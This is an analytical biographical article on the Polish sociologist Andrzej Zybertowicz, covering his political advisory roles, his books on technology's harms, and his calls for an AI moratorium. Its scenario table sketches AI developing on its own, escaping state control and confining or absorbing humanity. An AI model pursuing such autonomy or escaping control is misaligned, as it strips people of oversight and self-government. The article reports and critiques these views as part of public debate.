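# Andrzej Zybertowicz on artificial intelligence as a threat to civilization and the case for a moratorium

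## Zybertowicz's career, advisory posts and public platform

Andrzej Zybertowicz (born 1954) is a Polish sociologist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń who advised two presidents of Poland, Lech Kaczyński and Andrzej Duda. Since 2015 he has argued in books, interviews and lectures that digital technology damages the human world. More recently he has warned that artificial intelligence could end human civilization, or leave people alive but without much of what makes them human. He proposes slowing technological change. Before he began to write about AI, many Poles already knew him for studying secret services and as a combative ally of the conservative party Law and Justice.

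Zybertowicz worries most about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every relevant mental task. A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, usually for a limited time. His technological moratorium would halt or slow technological change so that societies can adapt to it. At first he meant technology in general, not just AI.

### From historical methodology to hidden interests

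Zybertowicz studied history, specializing in archival science, in Toruń and Poznań from 1973 to 1977, then took a job at the Toruń university, where he has stayed. He received his doctorate from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań in 1985 in historical methodology, the study of how historians get from surviving sources to claims about the past. He moved into sociology in 1989, completed a habilitation (the Polish degree above the doctorate) in sociology at the University of Warsaw in 1997, and directed Toruń's Institute of Sociology from 1998 to 2006. CYBERSEC Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, a speaker's biography for a 2017 cybersecurity conference, gives these dates and also lists visiting scholarships at Oxford, Cambridge, Sydney and Ann Arbor.

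Two details in that biography help to explain his later suspicion of technology companies: he became head of the institute's Group Interests Department in 2004, and he founded a postgraduate programme in the sociology of internal security in 2006. He has also written books and papers on intelligence services, according to another conference biography, Warsaw Security Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*. A sociologist of group interests wants to know who gains from an arrangement and who has reason to hide the gain, and intelligence services are the extreme case because their work depends on secrecy.

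That thinking extends easily to Big Tech, the few very large, mostly American companies that own the main digital platforms and AI systems. Outsiders cannot easily inspect those systems, and the owners profit from them. His earlier vocabulary still appeared in September 2026, in the headline of an article on AI that he wrote with Katarzyna Zybertowicz, which referred to "a world of global interests" and no-holds-barred games.

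This background prepares him to ask about motives, secrecy and power, so his claims about companies and states are better grounded than his claims about machines. It gives him no particular authority on how an AI system works or what it will be able to do in five years, and none of his degrees is in a technical field.

### Offices under Lech Kaczyński and Andrzej Duda

He began working in government in 2006, when Law and Justice was in power. Lech Kaczyński was president, and his twin brother Jarosław became prime minister that July. The table combines the two conference biographies with dated news items from the tag page *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz* on the news site Dziennik.pl.

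| Period | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Advisor to the Vetting Commission of Military Intelligence Services; chair of the Programme Committee of the Internal Security Agency's Central Training Centre | Warsaw Security Forum |
| July–November 2007 | National Security Adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński (in the other biography, "Chief State Security Advisor") | CYBERSEC Forum, Warsaw Security Forum |
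| From January 2008 | State Security Adviser to the President, Lech Kaczyński | CYBERSEC Forum |
| 2009–2010 | Head of the Energy Security Team in the Chancellery of the President | Warsaw Security Forum |
| By December 2016, until at least September 2024 | Adviser to President Andrzej Duda, with the title "Social Adviser" in 2017 and 2022 | CYBERSEC Forum, Dziennik.pl |

The 2017 biography lists him as State Security Adviser "since January 2008", which implies an unbroken appointment. This appears to be uncorrected older text, since Lech Kaczyński died in the Smolensk air crash of April 2010 and Bronisław Komorowski, from the rival camp, was president until Duda took office in August 2015. Neither biography lists a post at the National Security Bureau, which supports the president on defence and security.

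Duda left office in August 2025. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, immediately began choosing his own social advisers, including the paediatric surgeon Piotr Czauderna, whose appointment MedExpress reported in *Prof. Piotr Czauderna advisor to President Karol Nawrocki* (2025). It is unclear whether Zybertowicz has held any public post since Duda left.

### What a social adviser can do

The title *doradca społeczny* is easy to misread in English because *społeczny* here means something close to "voluntary", and the holder need not deal with social affairs. Duda's daughter Kinga, a lawyer, held the same title from 2020. TVN24's *President Duda's daughter appointed as his social advisor* reported Duda's assurance that she took no pay for the job, and according to The Tribune he described her as a volunteer. Zybertowicz's own terms may have differed.

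On 7 August 2015, the day after he was sworn in, Duda issued an order on how his office would run, published in the official gazette, Monitor Polski, as *Zarządzenie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 7 sierpnia 2015 r* (2015). A Head runs the Chancellery, and secretaries of state, undersecretaries and a director general direct the work that the Head assigns to them. The order divides the staff into sixteen units, from the press office to the archive, but does not mention advisers.

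The Head may authorise named officials and other employees to settle matters on the Head's behalf, and may set up teams for particular tasks and choose their members. An outside adviser would probably come closest to administrative work by serving on such a team.

In practice, a social adviser can brief the president, argue for a policy and give interviews under a presidential title. The order gives an adviser no power to instruct an official, spend public money or commit the president to anything. Zybertowicz had more formal authority under Kaczyński, when he headed a team inside the Chancellery, than he had as Duda's social adviser. Under Duda he mostly gained a public platform, which he kept for years. Newspapers introduced him as the president's adviser when he spoke about technology, but that title did not make his proposals those of the Polish state.

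### His part in the security debate

As Duda's adviser, Zybertowicz made his most distinctive contribution on information, but he also commented on conventional security. After the American strike on Syria in April 2017, for instance, he told reporters that Duda was in contact with the heads of the secret services and that terrorist circles might mobilise.

In early 2018 Zybertowicz proposed a "Maszyna Bezpieczeństwa Narracyjnego" (MaBeNa), which Widera (2018), in *MABENA CONCEPT*, translates as the Narrative Safety Machine of the Republic of Poland. It was meant to synchronise the "resources available to the state and society" and build an efficient system of communication. According to Widera, the system would have worked both between Poland and the international community and between the ruling party, Law and Justice, and Polish citizens.

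The second of these is awkward because a governing party's messages to voters are ordinary politics, whereas any state has a security interest in answering hostile propaganda from abroad. Treating the party's messages as a matter of national security invites the suspicion that the scheme exists to serve the party. The idea drew enough comment from journalists in the main Polish electronic media for Widera to write an academic article about their reactions.

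In the plan, Zybertowicz was already treating the infosphere, the whole environment of information and communication in which people form their beliefs, as something a state has to defend. In 2018 he proposed making the state better at influencing that environment. Two years later he was calling for technological acceleration to stop. The two positions are compatible, since a government might want better defences while it negotiates a slowdown, but they are very different policies, and the first is consistent with an arms race in persuasion.

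He returned to the theme in June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He told the newspaper *Polska Times* that Poland was spending billions of złoty on rockets and tanks and should also spend billions on a debate, started by Poland within the European Union, about correcting the basic formulas of democratic order. Dziennik.pl ran the remarks under a headline about the EU mainstream attacking Poland. It is not clear whether any state document or decision reflected his warnings about AI specifically.

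### How party politics colours his reception

Dziennik.pl lists nine items under his name between April 2016 and September 2024. Two are about technology, and the rest concern Polish party conflict, foreign affairs or his own mistakes. In December 2016 he compared the opposition's behaviour during a protest in parliament to that of schoolchildren. In February 2017 he said there were many signs that Lech Wałęsa, the former president and leader of the Solidarity movement, had been entangled with the communist Security Service in the 1980s and 1990s. The site pointed out that the service ceased to exist in 1990. Two months later he named Finland as a member of NATO, six years before it joined.

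Zybertowicz was also a target of hostility himself. In an open letter held by Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich), his wife complained of years of attacks on him, some from academics. She quoted Leszek Balcerowicz, the economist who led Poland's market reforms, as saying that if Duda had any decency and sense he would throw Zybertowicz out.

That quarrel was about politics and is hardly evidence of how people judge his views on AI. Still, readers who first encountered him as a partisan have a reason to discount what he says on other subjects, and they can cite the errors of 2017.

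Many readers do not discount his work this way. Academic reviewers judged his technology books on their merits. *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*, a company-blog polemic against one of his lectures, describes some reluctance to watch it, but attributes this to fatigue with pessimistic visions of AI. Members of an online AI community persuaded the writer to watch it.

### Books, interviews and articles

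His main works and appearances on technology are these, in order:

- 2015: *Samobójstwo Oświecenia? Jak neuronauka i nowe technologie pustoszą ludzki świat* ("Suicide of the Enlightenment? How neuroscience and new technologies devastate the human world"), a book of 522 pages on the damage technology does to human life. He wrote it with a team of four, Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski. Magala (2016), in *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej* ("The wiser, the more foolish"), reviewed it for the journal *Studia Socjologiczne*.
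- June 2020: an interview with the Italian daily *La Repubblica*, in which he compared the world to a car speeding along a winding road and proposed a moratorium on the acceleration of technology.
- 2022: *Cyber kontra real* ("Cyber versus real"), a book-length dialogue with Jarema Piekutowski in ten chapters, among them ones on work, the state, security and war. Miedziowe Fakty, a regional news site, quotes a reader's post about it from October of that year.
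- 2024: *AI Eksploracja* ("AI Exploration"), a book in which he answers Katarzyna Zybertowicz's questions about AI.
- By June 2024: the lecture on the catastrophic risks of AI that prompted the company-blog polemic, to which he wrote a reply.
- September 2024: an interview with Piotr Nowak for Dziennik.pl, under the title "AI is destroying our lives".
- September 2026: Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (2026), in *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital plague"), compare a poorly controlled development of AI with the Black Death. The article appeared in the conservative weekly *Sieci*.

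He also lectures outside the large cities. In Skierniewice, a town in central Poland, he spoke at a debate on what algorithms do to children, science and Polish culture. According to eglos.pl, he was more hopeful there than his titles suggest, saying that AI could become a tool of emancipation if people first regain power over the algorithms.

Zybertowicz's books have changed in form as well as subject. A research team produced the 2015 book, while both later books are conversations. In *Cyber kontra real*, Piekutowski played the moderate enthusiast and Zybertowicz the sceptic, though the reviewer Klaudia Rosińska thought his scepticism was only apparent. Conversation suits a writer who wants to reach people with no background in the field, but it also allows large claims with less support than an academic monograph would require. The 2015 book is therefore the natural place to look for the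 reasoning behind the later warnings.

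## The 2015 book and the claim that technology erodes human capacities

Near the start of *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?*, Zybertowicz writes that a process has begun which may leave people unable to understand their own fate. This would be the "suicide of the Enlightenment" in the title. In the extreme case, he writes, the same process may destroy humanity. He and his four co-authors use "the Enlightenment" to mean the belief that more knowledge naturally brings a better life and that reason can understand and control the world. They think this belief has produced technologies that now weaken human reason, which the belief relies on.

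### Why more knowledge may not help

The team begins with Immanuel Kant, who made "sapere aude" ("dare to know") the motto of the Enlightenment. In Magala's summary, they criticise Kant for addressing solitary thinkers and forgetting "the social character of reason". In *Neuronauka w perspektywie filozofii techniki i filozofii polityki* ("Neuroscience in the perspective of the philosophy of technology and political philosophy"), Stylec (2016) attributes a stronger criticism to Zybertowicz, that nobody can obey Kant's call because it assumes a false picture of how people come to know things.

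Zybertowicz takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that human culture produced scientific reason through slow evolution, and still changes it, rather than being designed by it. If that is right, people rely largely on habits, institutions and the judgement of others to understand the world. A society could then gain knowledge while its members understood less, if the new knowledge disrupted these supports faster than anyone could repair them. Whether this is happening is an empirical question that Hayek's theory cannot settle.

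Neuroscience is the team's first example. Zybertowicz and Jan Waszewski say that neuroscience, in essence, supplies tools that link states of mind to brain states which people can influence. Both a treatment for depression and a sales technique fit that definition. Such tools attract commercial and government interest, and Zybertowicz and Waszewski fear that neuroscience may rebuild the "architecture of our consciousness".

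Neuroscientists work with three rival models of the mind, one treating it as a computer, one drawing on evolutionary psychology and one stressing the body and culture. According to Stylec, Zybertowicz takes this as a sign that they construct the mind's properties instead of discovering them. This inference seems hasty, since rival models are normal in a young science and one of them may turn out to be right.

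Magala accepts that neuroscience is spreading into other fields. He cites an economist colleague in Rotterdam who went through medical school in middle age and now publishes on genetic peculiarities in the brains of the most effective salespeople. He is less convinced that neuromarketing could lead to genetically programmed artificial needs, and so to control over large populations. Waszewski and Zybertowicz support this claim mainly with arguments about solidarity with some animals and the worth of moral traditions. Magala adds that Maciej Gurtowski's chapter on human nature offers no evidence for it either.

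Gurtowski wants sociologists to accept the advance of cognitive science and make use of it, so the book both warns against neuroscience and calls for using it. Zybertowicz's later case depends much less on neuroscience. In his writing of the 2020s, companies steer people through what appears on their screens, without needing access to their brains.

### Automation and the tool stronger than its user

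Magala suspects that Zybertowicz turned to automation because he himself found the warnings about neuroscience too weak. Magala finds the arguments about automation more serious. Zybertowicz grants, following Hayek and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that civilization advances by sparing people the need to work everything out for themselves. But he warns that automated processes push out ones that people used to control consciously.

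He calls the computer connected to a network "the first tool that is more powerful than its user". A steam hammer is also stronger than its operator, so he must mean another kind of power, probably that the network gives other people knowledge of the user and power over the user that the user does not have in return. This reading fits his remark that the internet became a means of "quasi-voluntary" selling off of privacy. In an interview for Science in Poland's *Techno-enthusiasm is probably the most dangerous of modern ideologies, says sociologist* (2021), he gave the smartphone as an everyday example, saying that people think of it as a tool and fail to notice that they have become its servant.

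Magala contrasts this with the optimism of Matt Ridley, a British popular-science writer. Ridley compares a Stone Age hand tool with a computer mouse, which has much the same size and shape. People made the hand tool from local stone in almost the same way for hundreds of thousands of years. The mouse changes every few years, and millions of strangers around the world contribute to it, though none of them knows how to make a whole one. Ridley is delighted by this and sees it as the engine of progress, but it worries Zybertowicz.

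Their disagreement depends on what happens when a process that nobody fully understands goes wrong. Buyers find out when a mouse is bad, and it stops selling. But the paying customer for a social media feed is the advertiser, and a user who comes away worse informed may never find out. Ridley's example of the mouse is therefore rather poor evidence about feeds. It does show that not knowing how a thing works is harmless by itself, which Zybertowicz's general suspicion of automation tends to obscure.

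Hayek also warns that any attempt to build a whole new social order with new technology, including genetic engineering, must produce unintended side effects, some of them dangerous and contrary to basic moral standards. Zybertowicz asks whether anyone is responsibly supervising the present transformation. Magala thinks he is right to ask, and wants him to go further into how Google's profiling divides populations into something like gated estates, where an investor sees shares to buy and a football fan sees matches. Waszewski's chapter on surveillance partly covers this. Magala admires Mateusz Trawiński's chapter, which uses the WikiLeaks documents to reconstruct how American policy works in practice.

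In the chapter on power, Zybertowicz describes three institutions that regulate access to a society's resources: culture, which controls the ruling ideology; the economy, which regulates ownership; and the political institutions of the nation state. He points to Google's managers appearing alongside American officials. He also points to Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, who as prime minister of Luxembourg had worked with Apple, Google, IKEA and hundreds of other firms to create what Magala calls a tax haven. Zybertowicz concludes that democracy is in crisis, and that the main problem may be that the "people" cannot control the "elites".

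Magala places this criticism close to the Frankfurt School, the left-wing German theorists who attacked the Enlightenment in the 1940s. The similarity is unexpected because Zybertowicz is an ally of the right-wing Law and Justice party. His complaint about elites doesn't depend on his claim about human capacities, because large firms can escape tax and public control whether or not their products damage anyone's mind.

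### What people must not automate

Zybertowicz asks whether some ways of thinking, or some kinds of interaction between people, are so central to being human that nobody should automate them, because changing them would end the human world as we know it.

He looks for an answer in what he calls a "rational choice of the irrational essence of humanity". Magala explains that by "irrational" he means whatever resists the ideal of an algorithm that optimises life for everyone. The team does not give religion a monopoly on defining the good, but they hold that a society needs it for psychological balance and a minimum of decency. In their view, religious reflection on values, together with shared standards for judging conduct, maintains a moral framework. They ask sociologists to take the Christian view of the human being seriously.

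This argument defends religion as useful and would work equally well if every religious doctrine were false, so believers may find it inadequate. An old objection also applies: people who keep up a faith only for its social benefits may not get them. Zybertowicz still held this position in 2022, when he called himself a "Catholic agnostic" and said that communal habits need supernatural backing to last. A reader could also accept the whole argument and still not know which tasks, such as marking an exam or comforting a widow, a machine may do.

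He would keep the Enlightenment idea that reason has the right to question itself. The team concludes that societies should slow both science and technology, and that only democratic control can stop economic and political elites from using electronic networks to monopolise power. Magala, who discloses in the review that he attended doctoral classes with Zybertowicz in Poznań, calls the task ambitious but not mad, and achievable only gradually. Stylec finds the book's pessimism open to dispute, but she does not think the team's fear that human beings may soon become superfluous is groundless.

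### An opponent in the room

*Cyber kontra real* is a conversation in which Zybertowicz argues with an interlocutor. Early on, he calls techno-enthusiasm, by which he means the belief that new technology is good by default, the most dangerous ideology in today's world. He says it removes the critical thinking a society needs to judge its inventions. He adds that engineers are good at tunnel thinking, which helps them solve a narrow problem but hides how the solution will affect everyone else.

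Jarema Piekutowski, also a sociologist, argues for moderate enthusiasm about technology. *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce*, a notice of the book by the Polish journal of ideas Teologia Polityczna, summarizes the optimist's case: world poverty is falling, democracy is spreading, and technology companies offer excellent tools for everyday problems. Piekutowski also cites antibiotics and the revolution in health care. These are a strong answer to anyone who opposes technology in general, but they came long before the smartphone and are weak evidence about digital media.

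In her review *Wojna, której nie widać?* ("The war you can't see?"), Rosińska (2023) sets out the steps in the harm Zybertowicz describes. People talk and meet less, so they get worse at reading each other's emotions. Their empathy declines, and then they find it harder to work in groups. Each step can be measured, and the argument is only as strong as its weakest step. For instance, people who meet less often may still meet often enough to stay good at reading emotions.

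Zybertowicz fears that automation will leave people with a basic income and no source of self-respect. Piekutowski replies that a huge number of people dislike their jobs, and that work often takes away their dignity. Rosińska finds this naive because job satisfaction and dignity are different things. Piekutowski's point still holds, though, because he is talking about work that humiliates people as well as work that bores them.

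The book's largest claim concerns the infosphere, which Zybertowicz calls "poisoned". Platforms earn more the longer people look at the screen, and their algorithms favour brutal statements because those hold attention. This polarizes people, and extreme polarization dissolves shared norms. Rosińska thinks Zybertowicz and Piekutowski dwell too much on the split between Poland's two main political camps. Societies now also divide over vaccines, refugees, abortion and much else. She suspects many overlapping divisions are more dangerous than one, because people then find opponents even inside their own camp.

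Zybertowicz's main test case is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He argues that the West could not see clearly what was coming, partly because of the poisoned infosphere, and that individuals who did see it could not build agreement with others. He describes politicians so overloaded with online stimuli that they could not take in what experts told them. He concludes that the internet turned out to be a barrier to knowledge and that the war confirms this.

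The war confirms much less than that. Zybertowicz gives two other reasons for Western passivity, business interests and the work of agents and corruption, and either might account for much of it. Governments also misjudged aggressors in the 1930s, before the internet existed. His account of the pandemic has a similar weakness. He told Science in Poland that the digital revolution and the mobility that came with it helped turn a regional epidemic into a global one, but influenza spread around the world in 1918. He also said that digital overload fed fear and conspiracy theories, which is more plausible.

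### Why Rosińska calls his scepticism only apparent

The publisher marketed the book as a clash between a techno-sceptic and an enthusiast. Rosińska rejects the label "techno-sceptic" for Zybertowicz because he places his hope in conscience in the last chapter. He describes conscience as a small diagnostic and warning device built into the human mind, which could help people see why they need to slow down. Rosińska argues that someone who believes technology can serve people well if they listen to their conscience is not a techno-sceptic. She would instead call him enthusiastic, perhaps too enthusiastic, about human beings.

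In 2021 Zybertowicz told Science in Poland that he was a "techno-realist" rather than a techno-sceptic. He said that techno-sceptics want to fight technology, while he wants to prevent the harm from its uncontrolled growth. He cited the American lawyer Frank Pasquale's rules as sensible ones, under which robots should support human work instead of displacing it and bots should identify themselves as machines.

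Rosińska's reading fits these remarks, but the hope is shaky because Zybertowicz says in the same book that the digital revolution has degraded people's thinking and, as a result, their morals. Conscience is then one of the damaged capacities, and he admits that it may be confused or asleep. He expects the intuitive right half of the brain to help wake it, once people free that half from the dominance of the left. It is odd to rely on this after a book that questioned whether neuroscience discovers anything about the mind. Rosińska's own complaint is the lack of concrete advice on what individuals and societies should do.

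### The lost ability to diagnose

Zybertowicz later extended the infosphere argument to whole civilizations. He writes in *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii* ("What the 21st century is and will be in the field of new technologies") that in the first quarter of this century, information technology degraded the infosphere so badly that "as a civilization" people lost the ability to recognise and solve their own problems. He calls this ability civilizational diagnosis. Its loss matters more to him than any single harm because a society that misreads its problems cannot fix any of them, including whatever causes the misreading. He considers the digital revolution the first great upheaval in history that actively hinders people from understanding it.

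He argues that institutions can no longer sketch a diagnosis, but that "a few" people still can. This exception explains how he can write the essay, but it also makes his thesis very hard to test, because he can count disagreement from a university or a ministry as a symptom. He gives no independent way to tell the few who see clearly from the many who only believe they do.

His own evidence also weakens the strong version of the claim. In a lecture in Skierniewice in March 2025, he argued that the digital revolution had done more harm than good, and that overload and the race for publication points were ruining science (Wójcik-Brzezińska, 2025, *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach* ["Prof. Zybertowicz in Skierniewice"]). In an interview published with the report of the lecture, he cited research in the journal *Nature*, according to which breakthrough discoveries have been declining for fifty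 years. If so, scientists diagnosed a serious problem in their own institution, and a leading journal published the diagnosis. A decline that began in the 1970s also started well before the web and the smartphone, so they cannot have started it, though they may have made it worse.

The report of the lecture also includes the popular claim that the average human attention span is eight seconds, one second less than a goldfish's. No sound measurement supports this, and it weakens a case that has better material.

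By September 2026 he was applying the argument to AI. His *Sieci* column *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!* ("We are all stupid!") (Zybertowicz, 2026) is about what the internet has done to people's understanding of the world and themselves, and what AI is doing to it now, rather than the ancient point that humans grasp only crumbs of reality. He writes that time online leaves less time for other people, for nature and for one's own mind. The arithmetic is correct, but time online may not cause the kind of loss he means if it replaces television rather than conversation.

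His specific worry about AI, as he put it in Skierniewice, is that people who let algorithms decide for them lose their intuition and their ability to think independently. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not hand a task to AI, then see how well both groups do it without AI. If the AI users did worse, that would support him, but it would not show whether the lost skill was worth keeping, a question he raised in 2015 and did not settle.

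### Is this another media panic?

Critics of such warnings often answer that people have heard them before. Jastrzębski (2020), in *Cyberfobia i panika medialna* ("Cyberphobia and media panic"), lists dozens of alarming book titles about screens and the internet and describes a panic that has returned with new inventions for at least a century. Plato already complained that writing would ruin memory. Jastrzębski accepts that the internet may change the brain for the worse, but says writing and print may have done so too, and nobody measured it. The article objects to such warnings in general and never mentions Zybertowicz.

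Jastrzębski grants that some worries about children may be justified, but he objects to a style of research that could go on for decades proving that media do harm while others just as reasonably deny it. He also warns against treating brain-imaging results as settled knowledge when the field is so young. This warning counts more against the neuroscience chapters of the 2015 book than against Zybertowicz's later work.

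Past false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence, but they don't show that the latest alarm is false. Jastrzębski's deeper disagreement with the 2015 book is that he sees digital technology as a tool like a knife, which can slice bread or wound someone depending on who holds it. Zybertowicz denies that the user of a networked computer controls it. He has the stronger argument about social media, because the company that runs a feed can change what it shows, and to whom, while people are using it, whereas a knife-maker can't change a knife while someone is using it.

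## His warnings about AI and his calls for a moratorium

In the 2015 book, users lose control of their machines. In Zybertowicz's later warnings about AI, governments lose control as well, and in the worst case so do the companies that build it. He sets this out most fully in *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek*, an essay he wrote for issue 500 of the weekly *Teologia Polityczna Co Tydzień*. In the same essay, he argues that civilization can no longer diagnose its own problems. The essay is undated, but Zybertowicz looks back on the first quarter of the century and starts his forecasts in 2025, so he probably wrote it around the end of that year.

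Zybertowicz writes that AI was supposed to solve humanity's hardest problems but may turn out to be the greatest multiplier of other threats. He worries less about extinction than about a future in which the human world survives but is so altered that it has lost all human flavour.

### Three scenarios for the century

He describes three futures and divides each into the same three periods.

| Scenario and his odds | 2025–2040 | 2040–2060 | 2060–2100 |
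|---|---|---|---|
| A hard and painful path to human well-being, about 3% | Disasters discredit techno-enthusiasm; antitrust cases in the EU and the US end Big Tech's monopoly; states agree on a UN treaty | Regulation cuts Big Tech's profits and brings recession; automation causes mass unemployment; China and the US divide zones of influence | Societies keep technology under tight rules and can diagnose their problems again |
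| Digital authoritarianism with regional collapse, about 60% | Record lobbying blocks regulation; China exports "digital Leninism" and the US adapts it in the name of security | Cyberwars black out parts of Europe; AI steers opinion; human relations become permanently shallow | The American and Chinese blocs grow while poorer regions decline; billionaires build enclaves |
| Elimination or dehumanization of humanity, no estimate | States race towards self-improving AI; brain implants erode identity; AI simulations replace family ties | AI develops on its own and confines people to "mental reserves"; states lose control | AI destroys the species or absorbs the remnant into an illusion of well-being |

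Even the good scenario involves millions of victims. In it, wars, epidemics, financial crashes and fights between AI models turn people against techno-enthusiasm, which reasoned criticism fails to do. Leaders accept firm regulation only after that.

Zybertowicz uses "dehumanization" (*unie-człowieczenie*) to mean that people survive but lose their autonomy, their close relations and other traits he counts as human. He describes the present in similar terms. In his *Sieci* column of September 2026, he wrote that the name "social media" is fraudulent because these media work in a strongly dehumanizing way. According to Wójcik-Brzezińska, he said at his lecture in Skierniewice that children "are no longer people" but a product of corporate behavioural engineering. These claims give his third scenario a visible beginning, which makes it less like science fiction. But if a child with a phone already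 counts as dehumanized, it is hard to say what would have to happen for the scenario to come true.

Zybertowicz calls his probabilities subjective. He says nobody can rationally estimate the third, the chance of elimination or dehumanization, because it depends on unpredictable factors such as runaway AI development, but that it seems much higher than the first. His other two figures, 3% and 60%, still limit it to at most 37%. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, the third has a probability of exactly 37%, about twelve times that of the good outcome. If they don't, part of the 37% belongs to futures he leaves out, such as one in which democracies regulate AI tolerably well without a disaster first.

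The 37% includes survival in a diminished form, so it isn't a probability of human extinction. It also isn't clearly separate from the second scenario. In that scenario, he writes, by the end of the century people no longer know whether wicked oligarchs are in charge or AI models fighting one another behind the scenes. Some of the 60% therefore also covers a loss of control to AI.

In Skierniewice in March 2025, he told eglos.pl that the chance of getting through this phase without catastrophe was 1 in 1,000. This looks bleaker than the essay's 3%, but the two figures may be compatible, because the essay's path to well-being includes a catastrophe. On that reading, he thinks disaster is almost certain and a good recovery from it unlikely. He gives no method for either number, and they are best read as a pessimist's ranking of outcomes.

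The essay ends with a prediction that doesn't fit the ranking. If anyone is left to remember the 21st century, Zybertowicz expects them to remember it as a time of moral and cognitive blindness from which humanity escaped by extraordinary luck. By his own figures, authoritarianism is twenty times more likely than the path to well-being, so the people writing the history would probably live under the system he fears and might not consider the century blind.

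### Why he thinks the race will not stop itself

In his 2024 book *AI Eksploracja*, Zybertowicz argues that AI is dangerous enough to justify such forecasts. Banach (2025), in *Etyka biznesu wobec rozwoju nowoczesnych technologii* ("Business ethics in the face of the development of modern technologies"), quotes the main passage. Zybertowicz writes that AI will probably be the most powerful technology humans have created, more powerful even than nuclear weapons. He argues that people rightly treat weapons of mass destruction as a global existential risk, so they have even more reason to treat AI as one.

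A technology can be powerful without threatening the species. Electricity, for example, has changed human life more than any weapon has. Zybertowicz's argument that AI is a threat also relies on emergence, the appearance in a complex system of abilities that its designers did not plan. Emergence makes advanced AI hard to understand. He thinks the danger grows as models become more complex, and that many of their builders are too excited by their discoveries to see it. Banach also quotes his worry that a company can hardly protect a system from hackers if it does not know how the system works or what else it can do.

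A strength of this argument is that it does not depend on superintelligence, which he describes in the same book as still only a theoretical concept. He says AI would be the most powerful technology even if it never became superintelligent, so readers who doubt that superintelligence is possible still have to answer his argument. But a weaker AI could hardly end civilization on its own. People would have to misuse it or let it make decisions that they ought to make themselves.

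Zybertowicz expects people to hand their decisions over to AI. Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (August 2026) argue in *Transhumanistyczne lalki, czyli kapitulacja* ("Transhumanist dolls, or capitulation") that people once used technology to relieve their memory but now give up their fate by using AI to make their decisions. In the essay's third scenario, too, people quarrel over absurd questions until they capitulate voluntarily. In this version of the danger, AI does not have to seize control, because people find it convenient to give it up.

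In his account, four pressures keep the process going. Big Tech lobbies against regulation and profits from keeping people distracted. The United States and China each fear falling behind the other. Techno-enthusiasm makes the harm seem worth it. And the damaged infosphere prevents people from agreeing on what is happening to them. He adds that billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman promote transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits.

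His case is strongest when these pressures are taken together, because each blocks the remedy for another. Legislators could restrain the companies, but they hear from lobbyists and worry about China. A treaty could restrain China and the United States, but their governments have little reason to sign one while voters see AI as a saviour. A popular movement could change the voters' minds, but it would have to organise on the companies' platforms. This argument is hard to answer even for a reader who doubts the 60%. Zybertowicz admits in the essay that "we do not know" how to stop the digital arms race.

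In September 2026, Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Musk, the owner of xAI, supported an appeal by Dario Amodei, the head of their rival Anthropic, to slow the development of AI, according to PCh24.pl's *Musk, Altman i Amodei wzywają do spowolnienia rozwoju AI. Straszą komputerową superinteligencją* (2026) ("Musk, Altman and Amodei call for a slowdown in AI development. They raise the spectre of computer superintelligence"). Their appeal complicates Zybertowicz's picture of Big Tech, which in the essay resists every restraint. It fits his account of the race better, since the head of a company can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. A sociologist of group interests would also ask whether the leading firms hope for rules that hold back their challengers.

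In *Cyfrowa dżuma*, which appeared two weeks later, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz write that people must repeat "ad nauseam" that the greatest threat is a technological race without adequate safeguards. They take their comparison with the Black Death from *A Distant Mirror*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the 14th century, which they also value as a study of how societies react to crises. Tuchman writes that the plague killed a third of the people living between India and Iceland.

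Unlike the plague, AI is a human product, a point made in the article's headline. This strengthens the case for restraint, because companies choose to train each new model and could agree to stop, whereas no agreement could have stopped the plague in 1348. It also makes restraint harder in practice, because millions of people want what AI offers. Zybertowicz himself counts medical diagnosis and power grid management among its good uses.

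### Poland, the European Union and sovereignty

Zybertowicz is much more specific about the threats to states than about what a state like Poland should do. In an interview on globalization, he and Jurkowlaniec discuss what remains of a nation state's sovereignty when capital and law cross borders. Zybertowicz complains that much of the Polish establishment does not believe a state can strengthen its sovereignty by using its laws, budget and cultural resources creatively. He is talking about sovereignty in general, but a government could apply the idea to AI. It could, for instance, pay for public computing or refuse to run schools on foreign platforms, though these examples are not his.

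His most concrete proposal on Europe is still the EU debate about the democratic order that he wanted Poland to fund in 2022. He hints at other measures in the essay's good scenario, where European and American antitrust cases break Big Tech's monopoly and regulators ban personalized echo chambers, the feeds that show people only what they already agree with. He considers that future very unlikely, though he would plainly welcome these changes. Poland plays no part in any of the three scenarios, and he does not say what it should ask the EU to do first. This is a real gap, because if the race is between Washington and Beijing, a medium-sized country can influence it mainly through the EU.

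He also sees a danger to self-government inside each state. In *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności* ("Liberal ideology has fallen into the trap of utopianism"), Zybertowicz and Domarecki discuss "post-voting democracy", whose promoters think purchases, likes and app downloads are a more honest guide to what people want than ballots. A government could therefore add up this data and reform itself in response. Zybertowicz calls this utopian. Any such system has to select some data and give some of it more weight, and the choice is arbitrary. Whoever sets the weights would hold the power that voters had, and would probably be harder to remove than a parliament.

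### From a halt to technology towards control of AI

The 2015 book called for societies to slow both science and technology. In his conversation with Domarecki, Zybertowicz calls this a "technological moratorium" and says it is necessary to make it possible to slow social change. The conversation is undated, but it probably took place between 2015 and 2020, since it cites the book and mentions neither the pandemic nor chatbots. He argues that people must stop idolizing innovation and should often see it as a curse, because it tears apart social bonds.

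In that interview, he targets much more than AI. He also wants to slow the spread of the network into everything, including household objects, and what he calls the explosion of complexity. He gives no end date for the moratorium and doesn't say who would enforce it.

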